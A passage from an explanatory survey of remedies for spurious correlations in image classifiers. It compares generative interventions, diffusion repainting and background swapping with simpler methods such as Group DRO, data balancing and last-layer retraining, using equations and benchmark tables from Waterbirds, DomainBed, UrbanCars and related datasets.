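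The frequency branch of Cauvis is a filter and makes a small contribution. Removing the step that selects high frequencies lowered the average from 60.7 to 60.5, and removing the frequency transform lowered it to 59.8. Replacing the attention between prompts and image features with addition lowered the average more, by about 2.4 points, so Cauvis evidently benefits from adapting the prompts to the image.

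## The case for changing the training images instead

The altered images that helped several of these detectors still showed every cyclist on a bicycle. Other researchers argue that a real intervention should change the context, for example by moving the cow from a meadow to a beach. The training set would then resemble a randomized trial, in which patients are assigned treatments at random rather than according to their health.

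If each object appears on every background in the same proportions, ordinary training estimates the adjusted probability without a dictionary or a special attention module. New images can also fix violations of positivity by adding combinations missing from the photographs, such as a cow in a kitchen. However, it is hard to change the context without damaging the object or adding new spurious cues.

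### Steering a generative model

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses BigGAN, a network that turns a class label and a list of random numbers into an image. Earlier work had found directions in BigGAN's internal features that change the camera position or the background, and that have much the same effect in every class. The method, called GenInt, moves the features h of a generated image along one of these directions, r:

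$$h^{*}=h+\sigma s\,r-\mu$$

Here σ is the usual spread of the features along r, μ is an offset, and s is a random step. The direction and the step do not depend on the class, so the altered factor should no longer predict the label. This deletes the arrow from the confounder to the background in the causal graph.

Generating more images without steering would not have this effect, because BigGAN reproduces the correlations in its training data. Mao and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose background color depended on the digit in the training images but not in the test images. Accuracy was 8.3% for a classifier trained on the original images, 11.3% for one trained on unsteered samples from a generator, and 29.6% for one trained on steered samples. When the test images kept the link between color and digit, training on either set of generated samples lowered accuracy from 99.5%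 to under 60%, so this loss came from using generated images, not from the steering.

No generator controls every feature of the context. For an intervention on only some factors z, the paper derives bounds on the causal effect:

$$P(y,x\mid z)\;\le\;P(y\mid do(x))\;\le\;P(y,x\mid z)+1-P(x\mid z)$$

The distance between the bounds is 1 − P(x | z), so the best intervention is the one that makes real images most probable. If P(y | x) is 0.8, raising P(x | z) from 0.3 to 0.6 narrows the range from 0.24–0.94 to 0.48–0.88. In practice, any particular image is very improbable. The best log-likelihood that Mao and colleagues estimated was −5.162. Taken at face value, that is a probability of about 0.006, which leaves a range covering 99.4% of the possible values. The theorem therefore guarantees very little, although settings with a higher P(x | z) did produce better classifiers.

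The main test was ObjectNet, the collection of household objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet plus the images listed. The method in the last row also transfers the look of the steered images to real photographs.

| Additional training images | Standard augmentation | With added rotation and color changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 37.4 |
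| Mixup | 34.3 | 38.6 |
| Unsteered BigGAN images | 33.2 | 36.4 |
| GenInt | 34.5 | 39.2 |
| GenInt with style transfer | 34.7 | 39.4 |

Mao and colleagues report a gain of more than 9 points over the published ObjectNet result, but rotation and color changes alone account for 7.4 of those points. With the same augmentation, GenInt beat training on ImageNet alone by 2.0 points and Mixup by 0.8. Its lead of about three points over unsteered images is better evidence that steering matters. GenInt improved robustness without lowering accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which rose from 78.6% to 79.6%.

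### Composing shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, build the separation into the generator. One network produces the object's outline as a mask m, another its texture f, and a third the background b. A fixed formula combines them:

$$x=m\odot f+(1-m)\odot b$$

During training, all three networks receive the same class label and random numbers, and together they have to reproduce a BigGAN image. Further losses encourage a mask with a clean outline, a texture made of patches of the object, and a background without the object. After training, each network can receive a different label. The result might be a triumphal arch with an elephant's texture, standing in front of a viaduct. The 1,000 ImageNet classes allow a billion combinations of shape, texture and background.

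The classifier trains on equal numbers of real and composed images. It has three output layers on a shared backbone, and each learns to predict the label of one component. The shape layer, for instance, can't lower its error on the composed images by using the background. This training raised accuracy from 10.1% to 85.7% on digits whose color and texture matched the label only in the training set. Accuracy was 10.4% with ordinary generated images and 76.8% with IRM using five environments.

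On ImageNet, the composed images lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 74.0%. Sauer and Geiger also used ImageNet-9 to measure reliance on backgrounds.

| Training | Original images | Background from same class | Background from random class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and composed images | 94.2 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 3.3 |
| Only images with random backgrounds | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 0.2 |

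The gap fell by 4.0 points, 2.8 from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones. The gap can be misleading, because the network in the last row, which had a smaller training set, almost closed it but performed much worse throughout.

Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that the composed images are less realistic than BigGAN's, and that the method assumes one object clearly separate from its background. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) adds that a fixed set of components can't handle an unknown number of factors, and that training a generator for each is computationally infeasible. The objection about computation is weak for ImageNet, but only because the method started from a pretrained BigGAN, so training took 12 hours on one graphics card.

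### Combining one image with patches of others

Instead of generating pictures, a later method mixes information from different images inside the classifier. *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) considers a shift in which objects and backgrounds combine in new ways, while people still label images as before. Under its causal graph, P(Y | X) changes between training and test but P(Y | do(X)) does not, so a classifier that estimated the latter would carry over to the new setting. Images and labels alone cannot determine this quantity, and the method therefore needs three assumptions:

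- Every image consists of causal factors z and spurious factors w, and any confounding between z and the label runs through w.
- The network's representation r of the image keeps all the information about z.
- Given r and a second image x′, the classifier takes the causal factors from r and the spurious ones from x′.

The causal effect is then

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(y\mid r,x')\,P(x')$$

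This resembles front-door adjustment, but Mao and colleagues point out that r is not a true intermediate variable. To encourage the division of labor in the third assumption, they give the classifier only small patches of x′, which preserve color and texture better than shape. At test time, they average predictions over 256 random training images.

The training procedure has a gap similar to CICF's. It pairs each representation only with images of the same class, so the classifier never trains on, for example, a waterbird's representation combined with patches of a landbird. At test time the classifier has to make predictions for such pairs, and the data provide no way to check whether those predictions are right.

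On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.0% with ERM to 77.9%, slightly above the 76.9% reached by a method that uses context labels. But the same network reached 71.6% with a single second image, so the averaging in the formula contributed only 6.3 of the 25.9 points. Averaging mattered more on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes. With features from SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, ERM reached 27.4%, the single-image version 24.9% and the full method 29.5%. That data set has no separate validation images, and the researchers reported the best score on the test images, which may have inflated all the results.

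### Transformations that leave the cause unchanged

The methods so far try to separate the object from its context. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022) avoid this step in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*. They observe that people often can't write down the function of the pixels, g(x), that makes an image a cow, but know of some changes that leave it a cow. They call a transformation T causal invariant if g(T(x)) = g(x) for every image.

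They prove that, given all such transformations, data from one domain are enough to learn a classifier with the best possible worst-case performance across every domain with the same causal mechanism. A smaller set suffices if repeating and combining its members can turn any image into any other with the same causal feature. Rotation by one degree, for example, generates all rotations by whole degrees. Their training method, RICE, penalizes the classifier h when its output changes under a transformation:

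$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(h(x_i),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\max_{T}D\bigl(h(x_i),h(T(x_i))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

D measures the difference between two outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The method depends on someone knowing which transformations are safe, and it is easy to get this wrong. Wang and colleagues give rotating a handwritten digit as an example, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. A sufficient set of transformations for photographs would have to cover every pose, light and background, so the theorem does not apply to their experiments on real images.

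On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, RICE uses CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another. RICE raised average accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4%, and accuracy on sketches from 79.3% to 84.7%. Ordinary training on the same translated images reached an average of only 85.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from comparing each image with its altered version rather than from the additional images.

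### Repainting photographs with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and many can repaint part of a photograph to match a written prompt. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses one to change backgrounds. A detector and a segmentation model first find the object. The diffusion model then repaints everything else from prompts such as "lake" or "forest", making four versions of each training image.

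Next, the network learns to give two versions of the same object similar features, and different objects dissimilar ones. Finally, it trains as a classifier with Group DRO, which requires context labels and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with means and standard deviations over three runs. MetaShift contains photos of cats and dogs with different objects, such as beds and benches.

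| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| Recombined parts of existing images | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
| Repainted backgrounds, full method | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

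The full method has the highest score on all three, but only its lead on MetaShift is larger than the variation between runs. Without the step that compares versions of the same object, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, lower than Group DRO achieved on the original photographs, so here too the new images helped little by themselves.

Another approach keeps the misleading context and repaints the object. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, start with training images that an ERM network gets wrong, such as a dog on a bed classified as a cat. They locate the region responsible for the error, keep it, and use Stable Diffusion to paint the correct animal into the rest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.2% to 75.3% on MetaShift and from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds. It reached only 68.8% and 73.5% when they regenerated the whole image,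 so about half of the gain came from preserving the misleading region.

### Generators that learned the same bias

The main objection to all of these methods is that generators also learn correlations from their training data. If nearly every cow in that data stands on grass, a request for a cow on sand may produce tufts of grass around its feet. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) relies on this tendency. It trains a diffusion model on biased data, samples images that repeat the bias, and uses a classifier trained on them to detect the bias in real images. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a text prompt contains no causal structure, so the model fills in what usually appears together, and even a minor edit can cause spurious changes elsewhere in the image.

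One way to limit the effect of a generator's bias is to restrict what the generator can change. Yadav and colleagues leave the object's pixels in place, so the bias can only affect the new background. Their diffusion model was also trained on a much broader range of images than Waterbirds, and probably does not share that dataset's correlation between bird type and background. This helps less in fields such as medicine, where a suitable general-purpose generator may not exist.

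Another reply is that a biased generator can still produce rare combinations if someone asks for them often enough. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) adapts Stable Diffusion to the biased training set. It divides each class into clusters of similar images, teaches the model a new word for each cluster, and generates the most images for the smallest clusters. It also generates a balanced set for retraining the classifier's last layer. Without using context labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 79.1% on MetaShift. However, the method needs a few examples of a rare combination to start from. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, there would be no cluster of them to enlarge.

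A third reply is to specify the causal relations explicitly. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compare three ways of editing medical images. Suppose that a disease is more common in older patients, and an edit adds signs of it to a young patient's X-ray:

- A generator that follows statistical associations will also make the patient look older, and so repeat the correlation.
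- A generator that holds all other variables fixed will leave the patient's age alone.
- A generator that follows a causal graph will also leave age alone, because the arrow runs from age to disease.

The last two differ when the edit changes the patient's age, because the causal version then also updates the probability of disease and the fixed version does not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the causal approach can improve accuracy and fairness, but it requires knowing the variables and the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Holding the disease fixed may be better if the aim is to make age and disease independent in the training set.

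### Swapping backgrounds

A simpler way to avoid a biased generator is to cut out the objects and paste them onto backgrounds from other training images. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), people mark which patches belong to the object in a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds). A small network learns from these to separate objects from backgrounds in the whole training set. Another network fills the holes the objects leave, and the method pastes each object onto a random background.

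On the usual Waterbirds training set, background swapping beat every other method in the comparison by more than two percentage points of worst-group accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer then removed all the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the training data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ERM, from 82.2% to 27.6% for Group DRO, and from 90.7% to 15.1% for last-layer retraining, while background swapping still reached 92.2%. The clearest advantage of changing the images is that swapping can create the missing examples when positivity is completely violated, whereas other methods have no such examples to reweight or average over.

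General-purpose augmentation instead lowered ERM's accuracy on the reduced training set from 33.4% to 15.9%. This augmentation combined random color changes, Mixup, and a related method that pastes patches between images. The realism of the new images hardly mattered. Filling the holes with the image's average color lowered accuracy by only about two points compared with using the generative network. Leaving parts of the bird in the background lowered it much more, presumably because those parts still indicated the original label.

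Waterbirds is a favorable test for swapping, since its creators also pasted birds onto backgrounds, and swapping reverses that procedure. Spawrious, a set of dog pictures made by a text-to-image model, is less artificial in this respect. In one of its hardest settings, swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, reached 79.9% in the same setting without further training, but only 31.5% on Waterbirds.

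Swapping also can't supply a background that the collection lacks. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of augmentation with real images. This limit is the best argument for using diffusion models instead, because a prompt can specify a desert even if no training photograph shows one. Diffusion models can also edit attributes that no mask separates from the object, such as a patient's apparent age. However, they are much slower than swapping, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the speed and quality of generation have long limited this kind of training. Its method therefore edits the features of a large pre-trained network directly.

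## The case for simpler remedies without causal machinery

Some researchers try to reduce spurious correlations by balancing the data, labeling the context of some images or starting from a better pretrained network. They argue that ordinary networks already learn what a cow looks like, but fail on unusual backgrounds because using grass as a cue also lowers the training loss. If so, these simpler remedies should be enough. They don't require a mask or generator to change the training images, or a causal graph, confounder dictionary or approximation like the normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM), so they have fewer parts that can go wrong.

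### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, changes only the quantity that training minimizes. Sagawa and colleagues minimize the average loss of whichever group g, or combination of class and context, is doing worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here n_g is the number of images in group g. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the Waterbirds training set, so they have little influence on the ERM average. Under Group DRO, they determine the whole objective whenever their loss is the highest.

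Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed that maximum, however common land backgrounds become. This bound doesn't cover a background that belongs to none of the groups. Group DRO also doesn't estimate a causal effect, since it doesn't average over contexts weighted by their overall frequency.

The method fails if the network memorizes its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and minimizing the largest loss changes almost nothing. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is to tell blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

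| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The same restrictions that helped Group DRO made ERM worse. A network that can't fit every image will fit some poorly, and with ERM those are the rare group's images, because errors on them raise the average loss least. Group DRO's gains required only a modest loss of average accuracy, which stayed above 91% in every case. Its main drawback is that someone has to label the context of every training image.

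### Balancing the data

An even simpler remedy is to discard images until all groups are the same size, and then use ERM. On Waterbirds this leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 images, but in those images the background no longer predicts the bird. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, only 2.3 points below Group DRO.

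Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, treat balancing as one point on a scale. At each step, they compute the loss L_b on a batch with the original proportions and the loss L_lb on a less biased batch, and then extrapolate:

$$L=L_{lb}+\beta\,(L_{lb}-L_b)$$

In expectation, this is the loss on a batch in which a context makes up a share α + c(β + 1)(1/A − α) of its class, where α is its share in the data, A is the number of contexts, and c sets how far the second batch moves toward balance. Land accounts for about 5% of the waterbird images. With c = 0.5, that share stays at 5% when β = −1, as in class-balanced ERM, and rises to 50% when β = 1 and about 61% when β = 1.5. Asaad and colleagues argue that giving rare groups more than an equal share can help, because networks usually make more errors on groups they have rarely seen.

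### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that most of the network doesn't need retraining at all. They train a network with ERM on all the images, freeze it, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small data set with equal groups:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\bigl(W h(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

The frozen network h turns each of the m balanced images into a list of features, and W holds the new weights. The penalty, with strength λ, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Because training changes only W, this step is an ordinary logistic regression and takes minutes even on large data sets.

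The idea came from a test of what ERM networks learn. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the original images and on birds on a plain gray background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Original test images | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on matching backgrounds half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Birds on matching backgrounds 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
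| Birds on matching backgrounds always | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, and it misclassified most birds on the wrong background. Yet it recognized birds on a gray background almost as well as a network trained only on such images. It had evidently learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

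Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird contributes +2 toward "waterbird" and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird" even though it recognized the bird. Reducing the weight of the background features corrects the error without changing how the network represents the bird. On this account, ordinary training already mostly separates causes from context inside the network, which is what a causal module is meant to do.

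The networks in this test had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied many of the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and an object that was harder to recognize in the bottom half. The object determined the label, and the digit was a spurious cue. Some networks misclassified every image in which the digit and object conflicted, but a logistic regression on their features could still identify the object. This failed only in the hardest case, when the digit matched the label in every training image and the objects were photographs of cars and trucks.

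The next table compares worst-group accuracy in percent. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the images that a first ERM network misclassified.

| Method | Use of context labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| ERM on a balanced subset | Training and tuning | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 |
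| Last layer retrained | Last layer and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Last-layer retraining matched Group DRO while using context labels only for the validation set. On Waterbirds, it also scored 15 points higher than the causal method that combines an image with patches from other images. The comparison is rough because the causal method started from a weaker ERM baseline, but its added complexity gave it no clear advantage.

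### Limits of the last layer

Last-layer retraining is less impressive outside these benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures. On test images whose shape and texture match different classes, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

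Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, offer a possible explanation. They run a network on an image with a cue, such as the background, and on a copy without it. At layer k, they replace the features at the cue's location with those from the copy, and measure how much of the cue's effect disappears:

$$s_k=\frac{z(x)-\tilde z_k}{z(x)-z(x')}$$

Here z is the score of the predicted class, x′ is the copy without the cue, and z̃_k is the score after the replacement. Suppose removing a background lowers the score from 8 to 5. If a replacement in an early layer lowers it to 5.2, s is 0.93. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, s is 0.1, because the background's influence has already spread to other positions.

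Wang and Lu found this pattern across several data sets and architectures, and concluded that late corrections may change the output without removing the network's dependence on the cue. Their measure doesn't quite establish that. It shows that the original location no longer controls the effect, but the last layer receives features from the whole image and could still give the background features no weight. The difficulty arises when a single feature responds to both bird and background, because no weight can separate the two. Chew and Wang's experiment with photographs and digits suggests that this happens, since retraining the last layer removed only part of the digit's excess influence.

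### Equal tuning in DomainBed

Another argument for simple methods is that specialized ones often do better because the baseline they are compared with is weak. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this in their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used DomainBed, a collection of seven data sets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and sketches. They trained nine methods on all domains but one and tested them on the one left out. Every method got the same networks, the same augmentation and 20 random choices of settings per test. With three repetitions, they trained 45,900 networks in total.

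The table shows accuracy in percent under two ways of choosing the settings. In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's color and its label differs across domains. CORAL and MMD make the features of different domains statistically similar.

| Method | All data sets, tuned on training domains | All data sets, tuned on test domain | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on test domain |
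|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing the settings. IRM did much better than ERM on Colored MNIST, but only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using images from the test domain. IRM can therefore remove the kind of correlation it was designed for, but someone without test images has no good way to find the right settings, because color helps on the training domains and tuning on them favors networks that use it.

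DomainBed's results for plain ERM are a useful check on CICF, the method that approximates front-door adjustment with gradients. However, DomainBed did not include any causal attention modules, and most of its data sets vary style or camera location more than context. Its plain ERM reached 85.7% on PACS, 67.5% on Office-Home and 77.4% on VLCS, higher in each case than CICF, even when CICF used automatic augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. CICF may still be useful, but the comparison shows that changes unrelated to causality can produce gains of the same size.

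Later re-tests have mostly supported this conclusion. *ERM++* (2023) improved the tuning of ERM, and its version for vision transformers beat ordinary ERM by 15%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ERM++ also outperformed all recent specialized methods on DomainBed.

*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) re-ran IB-ERM, which adds an information-bottleneck penalty to ERM, on the wildlife photographs that Beery and colleagues collected. IB-ERM's published accuracy was 56.4%, about 10 points above DomainBed-style results for ERM. In the new runs, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM scored 49.0%, reducing the lead to 1.3 points.

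Specialized methods still make some progress. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports beating the previous best method by 1.8 points on the same wildlife photographs and by 0.7 on PACS. *Posterior Drift* makes a theoretical case against ERM. It proves that pooling all domains is suboptimal when the link between images and labels varies across domains, and that a method told which domain an image comes from can do better. But that method uses the domain to make its predictions and doesn't try to remove its influence.

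### Finding the exceptions without context labels

Balancing usually requires context labels, but two recent methods try to infer the groups from the network's behavior. Both assume that a network learns the spurious feature more easily than the real one.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a small part of the training set and then use ordinary ERM on it. They first train a deliberately biased network f_s, giving extra weight to the images it already finds easy. They then train a second network f_c with the loss

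$$\ell\bigl(y,\ f_c(x)+\log f_s(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose f_s has learned to recognize water and gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water, but only 0.05 for one on land. Before f_c has learned anything, the loss is about 0.05 for the first image and 3.0 for the second. f_c therefore learns mainly from images whose background suggests the wrong class, which pushes it toward features of the bird.

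Each image gets two scores, its average loss under each network during training. Images with a high loss under f_s are probably exceptions, such as a waterbird on land, and the method selects them first. It fills the rest of the subset with ordinary images. When the subset is small, it chooses these to cover the range of difficulty under f_c.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations. The selected subsets contain 10% of the training images, and the ERM networks weight the classes equally.

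| Training | Waterbirds | Colored digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all images | 81.2 ± 2.3 | 56.6 ± 3.4 | 73.2 ± 2.6 | 66.0 ± 2.8 |
| Group DRO, all images | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 58.7 ± 5.5 | 74.1 ± 2.9 | 71.3 ± 1.3 |
| ERM, random subset | 62.2 ± 1.8 | 1.8 ± 3.0 | 66.0 ± 1.8 | 51.1 ± 3.5 |
| ERM, random subset balanced with context labels | 92.7 ± 0.6 | 71.7 ± 13.8 | 70.1 ± 2.8 | 84.0 ± 1.2 |
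| ERM, subset selected without context labels | 91.9 ± 0.4 | 83.4 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 2.2 | 84.3 ± 1.7 |

The selection used no context labels, yet it did about as well as balancing with them on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and better on the other two datasets. This strongly supports the view that the mix of examples matters more than the architecture. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

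Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for exceptions in the network's features instead of its losses. If a network relies on background, a waterbird on land will have features closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird. Their method, NSF, uses this to split each class k into typical images V_k and exceptions U_k. It then estimates what the class average would be if both were equally common:

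$$C_k=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{mean}(U_k)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{mean}(V_k)$$

This resembles an adjustment with two equally likely contexts, but it averages features instead of predictions. NSF then learns to rescale each feature so that all images in a class move toward C_k, which shrinks the features that differ between typical images and exceptions. Finally, it trains a new classifier on equal samples from the two sets. These steps take a few seconds once the ERM network is trained.

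NSF raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 91.1% with a ResNet-50, and from 67.13% to 89.09% with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The transformer's average accuracy also rose, from 90.78% to 96.34%, so NSF isn't limited to convolutional networks. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for Group DRO with labels. NSF uses no context labels, but it learns its rescaling from validation images. Benchmark validation sets often contain a larger share of exceptions than the training data, which probably helps.

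Both methods need the bias to be strong. In the simplified model behind NSF, a share ρ of the images have the usual context, and the spurious feature is B times as large as the real one. The split into typical images and exceptions is correct only if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. With ρ = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about 5% larger than the real one, but with ρ = 0.6 it has to be more than twice as large. Fazla and Hashemi's analysis contains a similar condition. A correlation can therefore cause errors even when it is too weak for these methods to detect.

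### Large pretrained models

Better pretraining requires no knowledge of the bias, and the detection results strongly support it. In unfamiliar weather, a frozen DINOv2 backbone helped far more than any causal component. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) found a similar effect on PACS in a task of sorting images into known and new classes. With the same transformer architecture, accuracy was 73.3% with DINO pretraining, 87.7% with DINOv2 and 90.1% with CLIP. CLIP isn't an advantage with every architecture, though, since a ResNet-50 reached only 25.4% with CLIP pretraining, compared with 55.0% with ImageNet pretraining.

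These experiments vary weather or artistic style, and a model can handle both kinds of change while still relying on context. CLIP, for example, did very poorly on the worst group of Waterbirds in Roder and Schweighofer's tests. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that CLIP represents as very similar, and these pairs mostly share a background, even when the birds look quite different.

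In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) traced one spurious correlation to the pretraining data. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. To test whether models rely on this watermark, Li and colleagues added a transparent one to every ImageNet validation photograph. CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, classifies the images by comparing them with written class names.

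| Model | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in accuracy on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14, pretrained without labels | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION-2B | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 |

The larger models lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50, but all of them became better at recognizing cartons when a watermark was present. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion web images used to train some versions of CLIP. Collecting more data doesn't remove a correlation that exists across the web. Scale can therefore reduce reliance on a spurious cue without eliminating it, although these models date from 2023 or earlier and newer ones may be less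 affected.

### Several shortcuts at once

From a causal point of view, most simple remedies are weak because they require someone to know the bias in advance. Group DRO needs a context label for every training image. Last-layer retraining needs a balanced set, and it did worse than ERM when Roder and Schweighofer removed all the exceptions from the Waterbirds training data. Kirichenko and colleagues answer that virtually all methods for spurious correlations use context labels to tune their settings, even those that don't train on them. They argue that if the labels exist, it makes sense to learn from them directly.

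This answer doesn't help with biases that nobody has labeled. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study images with more than one shortcut, a spurious cue that a network can use in place of the object. Each image shows a car on an urban or rural background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the second object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

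Suppose someone balances the backgrounds and ignores the second object. The background no longer predicts the car, but the cow or hydrant still does 95% of the time, and the network can lower its loss by relying on it more. Li and colleagues found that existing methods often reduce reliance on one shortcut but increase reliance on another, which they compare to a game of Whac-A-Mole. For example, training a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures is meant to reduce its reliance on texture. But after this training, adding a watermark raised carton accuracy by 52 points instead of 40.

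*MiMu* (2025) found a related pattern in transformers trained on ImageNet-9 with added watermarks. The models relied strongly on background and weakly on watermarks, and they relied less on background when both cues were available. If cues share influence this way, removing one could plausibly make models rely more on the other.

*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reports further measurements. LfF, JTT (Just Train Twice) and DebiAN try to infer the exceptions without context labels. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy the networks lose when a watermark appears on ImageNet photographs, and when ImageNet-9 backgrounds come from a random class instead of the correct one.

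| Method | UrbanCars, worst group (%) | Loss from watermark | Loss from random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.2 | 26.6 | 5.5 |
| LfF | 35.6 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| JTT | 33.3 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| DebiAN | 30.1 | 20.0 | 7.3 |
| Sebra | 73.8 | 14.8 | 3.2 |

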